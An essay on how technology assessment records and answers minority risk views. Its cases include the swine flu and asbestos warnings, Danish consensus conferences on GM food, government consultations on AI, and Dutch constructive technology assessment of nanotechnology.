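# Bringing dissenting futures into the technology assessment of AI: structured methods and their record

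## Technology assessment and what counts as a dissenting future

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform decisions about it. A parliament deciding whether to fund, license or restrict a new reactor, drug or crop wants to know in advance what it will do, to whom, and what the alternatives are. Practitioners have never agreed on one definition. *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment* (Van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues, 1998) quotes two early ones. Joseph Coates emphasised consequences that are "unintended, indirect or delayed", while Cetron and Connor (1972) wanted an "early warning system" that would let society steer technology towards the public good.

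### From forecasting to the parliamentary offices

Technology assessment grew out of the technological forecasts that think tanks such as RAND made in the 1950s for large companies and government agencies. Over the same period the public grew more worried about side effects, some of which appeared only long after a technology came into use, and American analysts began trying to forecast social effects as well.

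The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, largely because members were hearing about new programmes from the people who wanted them and needed their own source of advice (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020). Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees too often took expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. The office's board had twelve voting members, all from Congress and split equally between the parties. A committee chair could request a study independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority-party member, which gave the minority at least an indirect way to raise questions.

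Over two decades the staff produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, which were meant to lay out options without recommending any. According to van den Ende and colleagues, the staff often based the options on different value systems, such as one favouring more government intervention and another relying more on the market. This handles disagreement about values better than disagreement about what a technology will do, because every option can rest on the same forecast. Congress ended the funding in 1995, during a drive to shrink government. Critics had complained for years that the reports came too late, leaned to one side, duplicated other agencies' work and gave the public too little say. The 1972 act was still law in 2020, but no office existed to carry it out, and Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office had taken over some of the work.

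By 1998 Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Denmark and the European Parliament all had technology assessment bodies serving their legislators. Practitioners had also lost some of their faith in prediction. Hardly anyone had foreseen the 1973 oil crisis, which made many existing assessments worthless. Many practitioners stopped claiming to be objective and began to treat discussion with the people involved as part of the result, alongside the written report.

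### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why better forecasting would not be enough. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the passage that later writers on innovation cite most. While a technology is young, a society could still redirect it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" because industries, jobs and infrastructure have grown up around the technology. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

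Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies that are cheap to correct, with low fixed costs, small units, mistakes that show up quickly, and more than one option kept available. He also wanted experts to be less dogmatic, and he worried about fields dominated by a single authority. For example, findings by Kehoe, the leading scientist on environmental lead in the 1930s, set a threshold for safe exposure that was wrong. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with a scientist arguing for a side.

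Early in a technology's development, disagreement among informed people is much of the available information, and an assessment that smooths it over discards that information while it is still easy to act on. Genus and Stirling point out, though, that Collingridge did not explain how to work out in advance who a technology will affect, or how those people would gain any influence over the decision once they were admitted to the discussion.

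### Dissenting futures and minority risk views

In every assessment, most of the people involved take a particular future for granted, even if nobody writes it down. A dissenting future is an account of a technology's development and effects that differs from what most participants or decision-makers expect. It can be more pessimistic or more optimistic than the expected future. A minority risk view is narrower. It is a judgement that only a few of the assessors hold about a risk. "Minority" here refers to the number of assessors who hold the view, not to demographic groups.

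The same opinion can be a minority view in one group and the common view in another. The usual example is the belief that genetically modified (GM) food is unsafe to eat, which has been rare among scientists and common among shoppers. It would be a minority risk view on a panel of molecular biologists, but the biologists might be outnumbered at a public meeting.

The two kinds of rarity also lead to different kinds of neglect. When experts reject a view that much of the public holds, newspapers and politicians will usually keep discussing it, but the experts may dismiss it as ignorance without examining the reasons for it. When a view is rare among experts and unknown to the public, nobody else is there to raise it, so it may disappear if the assessors leave it out of their report.

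### Four questions to ask of an assessment

Four questions test how an assessment treated a minority view:

1. Did the people making the assessment hear it?
2. Did they record it, with its reasons?
3. Did the decision-maker answer it?
4. What did later evidence show?

Dissent can easily pass one of these tests and fail the next. A member can object in a meeting, only for the report to omit the objection. A report can note that one member disagreed without saying why, which leaves the decision-maker nothing to check. A full statement of dissent can be published and go unanswered for years. A minister who rejects a warning and explains why has still answered it, and other people can then judge the reasons.

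The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows how an expert committee can pass over an objection. Hansen and Tickner reconstruct the episode from official records and later histories in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. After a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them, a federal committee on vaccines met to consider immunising the whole country. One member proposed making the vaccine but stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, because he thought one should be careful about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. By some accounts David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, talked it over with a few members during a break, and they decided that distributing a stockpile would take too long once people were falling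 ill.

That was a serious reply, but it was given during a break. Sencer's memorandum to his superiors then laid out four courses of action that did not include stockpiling. The White House budget office rightly asked whether the scientific community fully agreed with the recommendation. President Ford called in the leading experts, who voted unanimously to go ahead. Although the objection had been heard and recorded in the minutes, the president still had no way to weigh it.

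About 40 million Americans had received the swine flu vaccine when officials suspended the programme after finding a much higher rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still think it far from obvious that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew in 1976. Later evidence can show that a dissenter was right about the outcome, but whether the majority was unreasonable at the time is a separate and harder question.

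### An ignored warning

Hansen and Tickner's chapter is part of a larger collection of such histories, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume opens with asbestos, where the warning easily passed the first two questions but failed the third for decades.

Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins with Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. Other women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Although these reports appeared in an official annual volume that circulated widely among politicians, nobody refuted them or acted on them.

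In 1906 Montague Murray, a London doctor, told a government inquiry into industrial diseases about an asbestos patient who had said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray added that the disease was now less likely to occur because factories took considerable trouble over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list, and no one checked the story of the nine deaths. The people in the workroom presumably knew about the danger, but the committee had only one patient's account of it.

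Murray's reassurance was itself a flawed forecast, and people could repeat it for most of a century because asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. By the time doctors can count the victims of one generation's dust, factories have become cleaner, and someone can again say that the problem lies in the past. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". It is an example of Collingridge's dilemma in which the length of the delay is known.

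In 1930 a government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers with 20 or more years in the asbestos industry. Britain regulated asbestos dust in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions before 1969. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with long exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Britain decided on a full ban in 1998. At about that time, Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would cause another 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over 35 years. According to a Dutch estimate, a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims.

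The case also gave minority opinion some legal standing. Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization, and in 2001 the appeal judges ruled against Canada. They held that a government may base health policy on qualified and respected scientific opinion even if only a minority of scientists hold it.

### Counting the false alarms

People who collect ignored warnings pick the ones that turned out to be true, so someone who learned only from asbestos would conclude that decision-makers should obey every warning. According to the introduction to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the 2001 volume's editors recognized this bias and invited industry to send examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged. Filling that gap was one of the stated reasons for the second volume.

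Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed people in industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that someone had called over-regulation. To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must give at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. This test comes from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

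| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting on one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

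The other three real false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn to guard against a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude from this that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

The count supports a weaker claim, because the 88 cases are complaints by critics of regulation. Four out of 88 is therefore the share of those complaints that held up, not the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong. The definition also excludes any alarm that regulators resisted. Parents' fear that the MMR vaccine caused autism had no good evidence behind it and lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. That exclusion makes sense in a study of regulation, but for a study of dissent it leaves out one of the clearest examples of a minority risk view that was wrong and did harm.

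Resources' review of *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, gives a very different ratio. Mazur took 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. The two counts also disagree about the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries, which the review treats as a false alarm and Hansen and Tickner file under disputed evidence. Mazur also found that warnings were more often true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government agent or a citizens' group. This may well be sound as a rule about odds, though it would have counted against Lucy Deane's warning.

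Public opinion is no better as a shortcut. Consumers were reluctant to buy irradiated food, but expert committees from the 1980s onwards found it safe, and Hansen and Tickner sided with the committees. They left GM organisms among the disputed cases, although experts and shoppers seemed to be split in much the same way.

The question about later evidence has to cover dissenters who were wrong as well as those who were right, whether or not a regulator acted, and allow "nobody knows yet" as an answer. Swine flu counts twice, as a false official alarm and as a case where later evidence supported an ignored dissenter, the only committee member who wanted to wait.

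### Why AI raises the problem now

AI raises the same difficulty, with much less time to deal with it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and they describe the idea that AI could escape human control as "highly contested". Prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have signed public warnings about it. Critics call the idea scientifically unfounded and a distraction from harms that AI already causes, and the reviewers lean towards this view. Either side can be the minority, depending on who takes part in the discussion.

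Regulation came 33 years after Lucy Deane's report, but decisions about AI are coming fast. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the warning to the European Parliament.

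## Danish consensus conferences on gene technology, and citizens' panels on AI

A consensus conference is a meeting at which a small panel of lay people questions experts in public and then writes a joint report. The Danish Board of Technology developed the format and held the first one, on gene technology, in 1987. Parliament had set up the Board a year earlier to advise its members and encourage public debate about technology. The Board had about 12 staff and an annual grant of about 13 million kroner ($1.7 million), according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*. Other countries had held at least 19 consensus conferences by the end of 1999, 12 of them on genetic technologies, according to *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999).

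In the American swine flu case, one committee member's objection appeared in the minutes but never reached the president. A consensus conference removes one cause of such omissions, because a panel of citizens writes the report instead of the experts. But the organisers expect the citizens to agree, so an objection from one of them can still be left out of the report.

### How the Danish format works

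Each conference starts with a planning committee of six to eight people who know the subject professionally. *Experts on public trial* (Blok 2007) describes the committee's task as keeping the disciplines in balance. The committee approves the introductory material, which a science journalist often writes, and compiles the list of experts from which the panel will choose. The panel may therefore never hear a view that nobody on the committee thinks worth listing.

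Staff then recruit the panel by writing to, for example, 1,000 randomly chosen adults, according to the Board's own description, which the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* page reproduces. From those who want to take part, they pick 14 who vary as much as possible in age, gender, education, occupation and region. Panels usually have 12 to 16 members.

The panel members then meet for two weekends to read the briefing material, get to know each other, write the conference's questions and help choose the experts. These questions determine what the experts have to talk about, and lay people often ask about things that a risk assessor would leave out.

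The Board describes the public part as lasting three days, although some conferences have run to four. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answer the panel's questions in prepared talks. On the second morning, the panel asks individual experts for more detail, and members of the audience can also ask questions. The panel spends the rest of the day writing. A first draft is ready late in the evening. The whole panel discusses it, and small groups go over the answers again, trying to find what the Board calls "unanimous formulations". The next day the panel presents the document to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts may correct factual errors but cannot change the panel's opinions. The Board sends the result to members of parliament, together with the experts' written papers.

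The rules left some room for dissent. Marris and Joly quote the Board's guidelines, under which the panel should aim for the widest possible consensus and minority opinions should "only be allowed where the process reveals very wide differences of opinion". A large faction could therefore hope for a minority report, a separately marked statement of disagreement published with the main statement. A panellist who was alone, or nearly so, had to keep arguing into the night or accept softer wording.

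A panellist who disagreed could not ask for a vote and have the tally put on record. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the format, explains that consensus does not come from a majority vote or a negotiation. Blok adds that no records of the panel's discussions exist and that researchers cannot sit in on them. If a panellist gave up an objection, nobody outside the room can find out what it was.

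### Gene technology in 1987 and gene therapy in 1995

The 1987 panel took up gene technology in industry and agriculture when Danish politicians were already wary of it. Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, writes that a heated public debate had led to a 1986 law that all but banned the release of genetically modified organisms. Because a law alone could not create public trust, parliament also paid for an information campaign that ran from 1987 to 1990.

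After the conference, parliament declined to fund gene technology on animals in a research programme. Lay panels rarely get a more concrete response. The panel's influence is hard to judge, because parliament was already leaning that way and relaxed the ban only in 1991, in response to a European directive. The funding decision could also have followed from either a united or a divided panel, so it does not show whether anyone's objection was lost in the process.

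A conference can also influence policy without being right. The Board held one on food irradiation in 1989, and parliament afterwards adopted a policy against irradiating food, except for dry spices. Denmark kept to that policy. Hansen and Tickner later classed food irradiation as one of four real false alarms.

In 1995 the Danish Board of Technology asked a consensus conference panel whether Denmark should allow gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. The Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) reports that researchers first tried the therapy on people in 1990 and that more than 100 trials were due in 1995. The panel met at a Copenhagen theatre from 22 to 25 September. Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, lists 11 members, which is fewer than usual.

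Some of the questions were ones any medical regulator would ask, such as whether the methods were safe and whether a patient's children could inherit the changes. Others were about what the treatment would cost, who should get it first, and how people would come to think of illness, and of themselves, as doctors made more and more "repairs" to the body.

The experts' answer to the panel about patents is open to question. They said that patents could not cover medical treatments, citing Danish patenting practice. This was accurate for methods of treating a patient, but European patent law did allow patents on products used in a treatment. Gene therapy depends on such products, including the engineered gene and whatever carries it into the cell. Because the panel was worried about cost, the patents on products were probably more important to it than the exclusion of methods.

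The format has no good safeguard against this. On the last day the experts can correct the panel's factual errors, but nobody is assigned to correct the experts' own. Catching those depends on another expert who knows better being present and speaking up, and so again on the planning committee's list.

### The controversy over genetically modified food

Scientists produced the first GM plant in 1983, and farmers first grew GM crops on a large scale in 1996, mostly soya, maize and cotton in the United States. Much of the European argument was about Bt176, a maize that resisted insects and a weedkiller. In 1994 the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy applied through France to sell it. In June 1996 the environment ministers of 13 member states voted against it, one abstained and only France's voted in favour. The European Commission authorised the maize anyway, as the rules permitted. In February 1997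 France announced that the maize could be sold there but not grown. The chairman of the French expert committee that had backed the maize resigned the next day.

Supporters of genetically modified crops promised higher yields, less pesticide and hardier plants for poor countries. Opponents feared that modified genes would spread to wild plants, that pests would become resistant, and that a few companies would control the seed supply. British field trials later tested some of the environmental claims. Many people did not trust the authorities. For *Debating the future of genetically modified plants*, Borch and Rasmussen (2003) asked Danes with an interest in the subject for arguments on both sides, and 112 people sent in about 600 statements.

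Between 1996 and 1999, eight countries held their first consensus conference, all on GM food. The crops were already on the market, and Marris and Joly think governments mostly wanted a way out of a dispute that the usual expert committees had failed to settle, and had not suddenly become enthusiastic about public participation. This was quite far from the Board's original idea, which was to let lay people judge a technology while the choices were still open.

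### Three lay reports on GM food

The Danish panel on GM food met in March 1999 and had 14 members. Its 13 experts included plant scientists, officials, and the head of the patent department at the food ingredients company Danisco, as well as critics of GM food such as the head of Greenpeace Denmark and an activist from the environmental group NOAH. In the final document, available in Italian as the Danish Board of Technology's *Documento finale della Conferenza di Consenso sui cibi geneticamente modificati* (1999), the panel wrote that the experts disagreed strongly about how serious the effects on nature would be, and it attributed the disagreement to ideology as well as science. The document is a fairly good record of expert dissent.

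On health, the panel mostly followed the experts, who saw no current effect on fertility or the immune system. Its own contribution was to take up risks that lay outside the approval procedure:

- **Market power.** The panel wanted patents to last only five years, companies to lose the rights to patents that they did not use, and developing countries to use the technology free of charge.
- **Liability.** It expected that blame for any damage would be hard to prove, so it proposed a levy on all producers to pay for a compensation fund.
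- **Time.** Approvals should run for at most seven years, after which the authorities would look at the crop again.
- **Ethics.** The approval procedure had no ethical part at all, and the panel wanted ethics to count as much as the technical questions.

The panel put several of these risks into its questions before the hearings began, so every side had to address them. It shouldn't be credited with thinking of these risks first, though, because the experts included critics such as Greenpeace.

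The panel's document has no minority statement. Søren Gram, the Board's project manager, wrote in the preface that it contained the assessments and recommendations on which the panel had been able to agree. The fourteen members were chosen for their differences and answered ten broad questions about a subject that was dividing Europe, so they probably disagreed on some points, but a reader cannot tell what they left out.

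It is not clear that anyone in government replied, and Participedia has no information on whether the recommendations became policy. Three months after the conference, Denmark joined France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg in declaring that they would hold up new approvals of GM crops. Together the five had enough votes to block them. The informal moratorium was meant to last until the European Union had stricter rules, and a new directive came into force in October 2002. The Danish panel had asked for strict regulation, not a halt, so the moratorium was at most a partial answer.

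Norway's panel met in October 1996. The organisers chose 16 people from about 400 who had answered newspaper advertisements. One of their stated aims was for the panel "to give unanimous advice", which it did. In the National Committees for Research Ethics' *Fast Salmon and Technoburgers* (1997), the panel concluded that Norway had no need for GM food at the time, and it opposed using genetic modification on animals for food. It also noticed that ecologists were more worried about the environment than genetic engineers were, and decided to give the ecologists more weight. As in Denmark, the record includes the experts' disagreement but not the panel's.

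After the Norwegian conference, three panel members sorted the experts' objections to the draft into corrections of fact and differences of opinion, and only minor adjustments to the text followed. This protected the panel's conclusions from the experts, but nobody set apart the points on which the panel's own members had differed.

The French government announced a "citizens' conference" in November 1997, along with a decision to let farmers grow Bt176 maize after all. Campaign groups complained that it was consulting the public about something it had already decided. Organisers and critics agreed that the event should not be called a consensus conference, because in France the word "consensus" suggested manipulation. In June 1998 the panel of 15 questioned 27 experts and worked overnight for about 20 hours on its report. Observers summed up the result as "yes, but". The panel wanted clear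 labelling, liability laws, more public research and no antibiotic resistance genes, and said that until these conditions were met "part of the panel believes that a moratorium would be advisable".

Marris and Joly call such a statement unusual, but it gives little detail. It does not say how many people were in that part of the panel, or give their reasons apart from the unmet conditions. Anti-GM activists also often misused it by quoting the call for a moratorium without its conditions.

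Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament who ran the conference, annexed the panel's document to his own report and defended his view where he disagreed with it. For instance, the panel wanted no antibiotic resistance genes, while he wanted to judge some of them case by case. The government never explicitly responded to the panel. In July it approved two more kinds of GM maize but put a two-year moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape, which can cross with wild relatives. This gave the minority part of what it had asked for, but no official said whether its view had influenced the decision.

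Some dissenters outside the panel had less chance to be heard. The French steering committee included only scientists and social scientists, although the Danish board advises organisers to include interested parties or at least hold a hearing for them. Several environmental groups refused to take part. The organisers took the themes for the preparatory weekends from Le Déaut's private interviews with experts. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares the French conference with a Swiss one on electricity, held a month earlier, and concludes that how democratic a conference is depends heavily on how the organisers first frame the issue. France later tried a different design, a small working group on genetically modified vines whose members were chosen for their different outlooks.

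### Does seeking consensus hide disagreement?

In *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, Horst and Irwin argue that consensus is a political and ideological formation, not just the absence of disagreement, and ask how being expected to agree affects people. They connect the Danish model with the *folkelig*, roughly "of the people". If they are right, a Danish panel's unity owes something to Danish habits and does not simply show that 14 people happened to think alike.

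The French conference is a rough test of whether culture matters more than the drafting rule. According to its facilitator, the French panel had in effect the same instructions about consensus as a Danish one, but the French organisers found the word distasteful, and the panel split. This fits the idea that culture matters more, but it is only one case. The split could also be explained by the hearings, where several people, including scientists, Greens and representatives of a farmers' union, urged the panel to call for a moratorium.

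Blok's evidence suggests the opposite, at least for the experts. He studied a May 2003 Danish conference on environmental economics, a field that tries to put prices on things like clean air so that governments can compare costs and benefits. The panel heard from economists and from people who rejected the whole approach. The economists had to defend assumptions they normally took for granted, and Blok thinks they fared badly because they did not reflect on their own values. He suggests that such events are also "expert dissent conferences". Despite his criticism, he thinks the format is among the best practical models of public deliberation.

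The criticism seems right about the lay panel and wrong about the experts. The hearings bring expert disagreement into the open, and the Danish and Norwegian panels both recorded it. But the closed drafting session, where recording a citizen's dissent depends on the goodwill of 13 tired people, removes most traces of disagreement among the citizens.

The main argument for seeking consensus is political. The encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences* describes the aim as recommendations that the panellists "can all endorse" and can hold up against partisan advocates. A politician can ignore a divided report or pick the half that suits. The fate of the French moratorium sentence shows that this worry is reasonable. *Beyond Consensus?* (2017), a reply to Irwin by critics of consensus-driven participation, takes up his related question of whether people should also value "the art of closure",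 which matters because somebody eventually has to decide.

The evidence that unanimity brings influence is mixed. The Board cites as a success a ban on using gene tests in hiring and insurance, and Heierbacher describes a 1992 ban on compulsory blood tests for job applicants that came partly from a conference. But Heierbacher also reports a survey in which 75% of Danish members of parliament knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had been to one. Of those who knew about them, only 13% thought the conferences sometimes led to debates, laws or other initiatives in parliament. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, also surveyed and interviewed members of parliament, and concluded that participation should support decision-making, not replace it.

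The survey has no comparison group of split reports, so it cannot show whether they would have done better or worse. Still, agreement removes none of the obstacles that Heierbacher lists. Reports came years too early or a few months too late, members of parliament rarely turned up to meetings about them, and many doubted that lay people could produce good decisions. The case for hiding disagreement therefore rests on a benefit that nobody has measured, and hiding it discards information that an assessment exists to collect.

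The Danish government dissolved the Board in 2011, after it had run more than 20 consensus conferences. It carried on as a private body, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation. The foundation still uses the format, but its panels no longer report through a public institution that parliament created to advise it.

Denmark also had other ways of handling disagreement. Participedia's entry on a Danish citizens' jury on GM plants reports what the majority of its 16 members thought, which reveals that there was a minority. Borch and Rasmussen went further and sought out disagreement. They thought the Danish GM debate had reached a deadlock, so they asked stakeholders whether they agreed with each of 36 contentious statements and how much the issue behind it would matter in future. They then gave priority to the statements that divided people most evenly and seemed likely to matter most. Four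 stood out, including the claims that developing countries need GM crops to feed themselves and that nobody can know the long-term consequences.

Campaign groups suspected the project of favouring GM crops, and it was difficult to recruit any of their members for the first workshop. This was a problem because no method can rank a disagreement if one side is absent.

### Public consultations on AI

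When governments began to ask the public about AI, some simply published a call for written comments. This is cheaper than a lay panel and does not require participants to agree. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three such consultations, chosen from countries that published the comments they received.

| Country | Subject | Open for comment | Submissions | From individuals | What officials did with them |
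|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Safe and responsible AI | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510 | 36% of the 447 published | Published a response five months later |
| Colombia | Draft plan for adopting AI | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | 1% (58% came from academia) | Issued the final plan six days later |
| United States | AI models that anyone can download | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | 74% | Mentioned the consultation in a July report |

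Dissent is on record in all three, since anyone can read the published objections in the writers' own words. A Danish panellist who gave way during the drafting left no such record. But a published comment does not show how many other people share the view, and no expert has to answer it in public. Officials also chose the questions. The American agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few of them.

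The officials' replies differed more than Aaronson and Moreno suggest in finding none of the three governments truly responsive. Their verdict is fair for Colombia, whose final plan kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and built some of them into the text, but readers could not check this. The verdict is also fair for the United States, whose report acknowledged the consultation without showing what difference it had made.

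The verdict seems harsh on Australia. The Australian government's response linked particular concerns to particular measures, including a temporary expert group on safeguards, which was set up and ran until September 2024. It also took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and one anonymous individual. But replying to a suggestion is easier when the government means to follow it, so the test for a minority view of risk is whether officials explain why they are not following it.

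The Australians also did more to seek out participants, holding a virtual town hall with 345 people and 11 smaller round tables, though they did not publish who came. Even so, most of the submissions came from organisations. None of the three governments gave a randomly chosen group of citizens the weeks of preparation that the Danish board thought necessary.

A more direct break with the Danish approach came from a workshop on openness in AI (roughly, how much of a model its developers let others see, use and change). In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose not to seek consensus, because consensus-seeking discussion is known to suppress minority perspectives. Seventy-five people registered, more than half of them academics and the rest mostly from companies and non-profit groups. After a day of talks, participants worked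 in groups of seven to nine to imagine a desirable world ten years ahead, propose actions that would lead there, and list the research still missing.

The participants agreed easily on what world they wanted but much less on how to reach it. Smith and colleagues identify four tensions. The proposals differed on whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to something else, and on whether to spread open models as widely as possible or put more weight on people's ability to use them. They also differed on whether the law should force companies to open their models or allow exceptions where full openness could do harm, and on whether openness is enough by itself or achieves little without good governance.

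A consensus document would probably have smoothed over the four tensions with a phrase like "appropriate openness". The tensions are more informative to a policymaker, but they fall short of a record of dissent. The researchers identified them mainly from proposals that could not both be carried out, rather than from arguments between participants. The person who led the analysis had also helped to run the workshop. The results do not show how many people stood on each side or what would have changed their minds.

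The choice of guests was also a limitation. The organisers looked for people with experience of open source projects or of work on equity, human rights and sustainability in AI. Someone who thought developers should keep the most capable models closed, because anyone could misuse open ones, would probably have been in a small minority, if invited at all.

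## Constructive technology assessment of nanotechnology in the Netherlands

Constructive technology assessment (CTA) tries to bring new people and concerns into design work while the designers can still change course, whereas a Danish lay panel advised parliament on technologies that scientists and companies had mostly designed already. Dutch researchers began to develop CTA in the late 1980s, and in the 2000s they turned to nanotechnology, the engineering of structures measured in billionths of a metre. NanoNed, a consortium of eight Dutch research institutes, made technology assessment part of its programme and paid doctoral students to study the social side of what its laboratories were developing.

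### Promotion and control

Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, criticise the established division of labour between the people who promote a new technology and the people who control it. Schot describes this division in an encyclopedia entry, *Constructive Technology Assessment*. Designers in laboratories are free to tinker without considering social effects, for fear that considering them would hamper creativity. Regulators later limit how people use the result, but they do not steer the design. For instance, they can require a filter on a chimney when the real remedy would be a process that burns much less fuel.

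Conventional technology assessment mostly advises public policymakers, so it leaves this division in place. CTA tries to get developers, regulators, users and others to interact during design. *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (Schot, 2001) gives two examples of what happens when they don't. Carmakers invite drivers to try a new model and fill in a questionnaire about comfort, speed and acceleration, then conclude that drivers want more of all three. In 1995, residents of Groningen worked out new traffic plans for their city in a series of workshops, but the engineers who designed the traffic system were not there.

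Schot and Rip name three strategies for CTA. In technology forcing, a government sets a requirement that existing products cannot meet, as California did in 1990 when it told carmakers to start selling zero-emission cars. Strategic niche management shelters a new technology from ordinary competition while people try it out, for example in local experiments with electric vehicles. Loci for alignment are places where promoters and controllers can meet and adjust to each other, and can be as small as an afternoon workshop.

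The Dutch nanotechnology projects used workshops, which can include a dissenting view if an organiser is willing to invite someone who holds it. Technology forcing can advance a minority view only after a government has adopted it.

### Enactors and selectors

Such meetings are hard to run because developers and other people judge a technology in different ways. Te Kulve (2014), in *Anticipating Market Introduction of Nanotechnology-Enabled Drug Delivery Systems*, calls the two groups enactors and selectors, building on a distinction by the management researchers Garud and Ahlstrom. Enactors are trying to make a particular technology succeed. They see the world as a set of obstacles to it, may play down costs and risks, and tend to dismiss opponents as irrational or as following their own agenda. Selectors see the same technology as one option among several. Drug regulators, health insurers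 and campaign groups are usually selectors, as are patients who have tried several medicines.

People can move between the roles of selector and enactor. Van Merkerk (2007), in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, gives the example of a venture capitalist, who is a selector while comparing companies and becomes an enactor after investing in one.

Enactors do talk about risk. The promoters of nanotechnology remembered the European fight over GM food and worried about a repeat. Te Kulve and Rip (2011) call this fear of the public's possible fears "nanophobia phobia" in *Constructing Productive Engagement*. A developer who brings up public concern may therefore be thinking only about sales, not about whether the concern is justified. We would learn little about whether anyone heard a minority view of risk by counting how often risk came up in a workshop.

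### How a workshop runs

The organiser first spends months studying the field by reading reports, interviewing people and going to conferences. Te Kulve and Rip want the organiser to find out how the technology is developing, how willing companies are to coordinate with others, who has influence, and which outside parties might matter later. Insurers are one example. In 2004 the reinsurer Swiss Re published a report on the risks of nanoparticles, which made a previously disputed concern respectable.

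The organiser then writes socio-technical scenarios, often three, which are stories of how a technology and the people around it could develop together. Each starts from a real difficulty in the field and describes how somebody tries to overcome it and how others react. Te Kulve calls the scenarios controlled speculations, because the organiser invents the events but bases them on what is already happening. Some speculation is unavoidable when neither the products nor their effects exist yet, though critics of anticipatory governance have disputed how much of it is useful.

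Organisers should then invite both enactors and selectors. About a week before the workshop, they send participants a document with the scenarios, an analysis of the current situation and a list of difficult choices. The workshop takes half a day. Organisers can use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Some weeks later, the organisers interview participants to find out whether anything has changed.

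The group does not have to agree or write a joint report, unlike groups in a consensus conference or in interactive technology assessment, the relative of CTA that France used for its GM vines. Nobody therefore has to drop an objection to get a text finished on time.

### Lab-on-a-chip devices

A lab-on-a-chip moves tiny amounts of liquid through channels on a chip, so that a nurse, or perhaps a patient at home, could do a blood test that now requires a laboratory. Between May 2005 and February 2006, van Merkerk ran a CTA exercise on the medical uses of these devices. Participants first read two short texts on the history and science of the field. Each then built a personal scenario in a one- to two-hour interview, covering technical, economic, political and social matters. The interviews produced 54 scenarios, and 50 people finally attended one of four workshops.

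Two workshops were for insiders, almost all scientists and company staff. The other two also included health professionals, a health insurer, policymakers and a venture capitalist. In each pair, one workshop began with participants presenting their scenarios. In the other, van Merkerk listed the ten issues on which the 54 scenarios differed most, and the group voted on which to discuss.

In the mixed workshop that voted, the question of what the real market would be in 2010 got the most votes, eight of 36. The privacy and availability of genetic information got none. The interviews had uncovered a disagreement about genetic privacy, and the vote removed it from the agenda. Participants could propose their own topics in the next round, but the discussion turned to how unclear the health care market was and who would pay for new tests.

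Two months later, the project interviewed all 50 participants by telephone.

| Reported effect | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Would change something in their own scenario | 85% |
| Now took more parties or more aspects into account | 75% |
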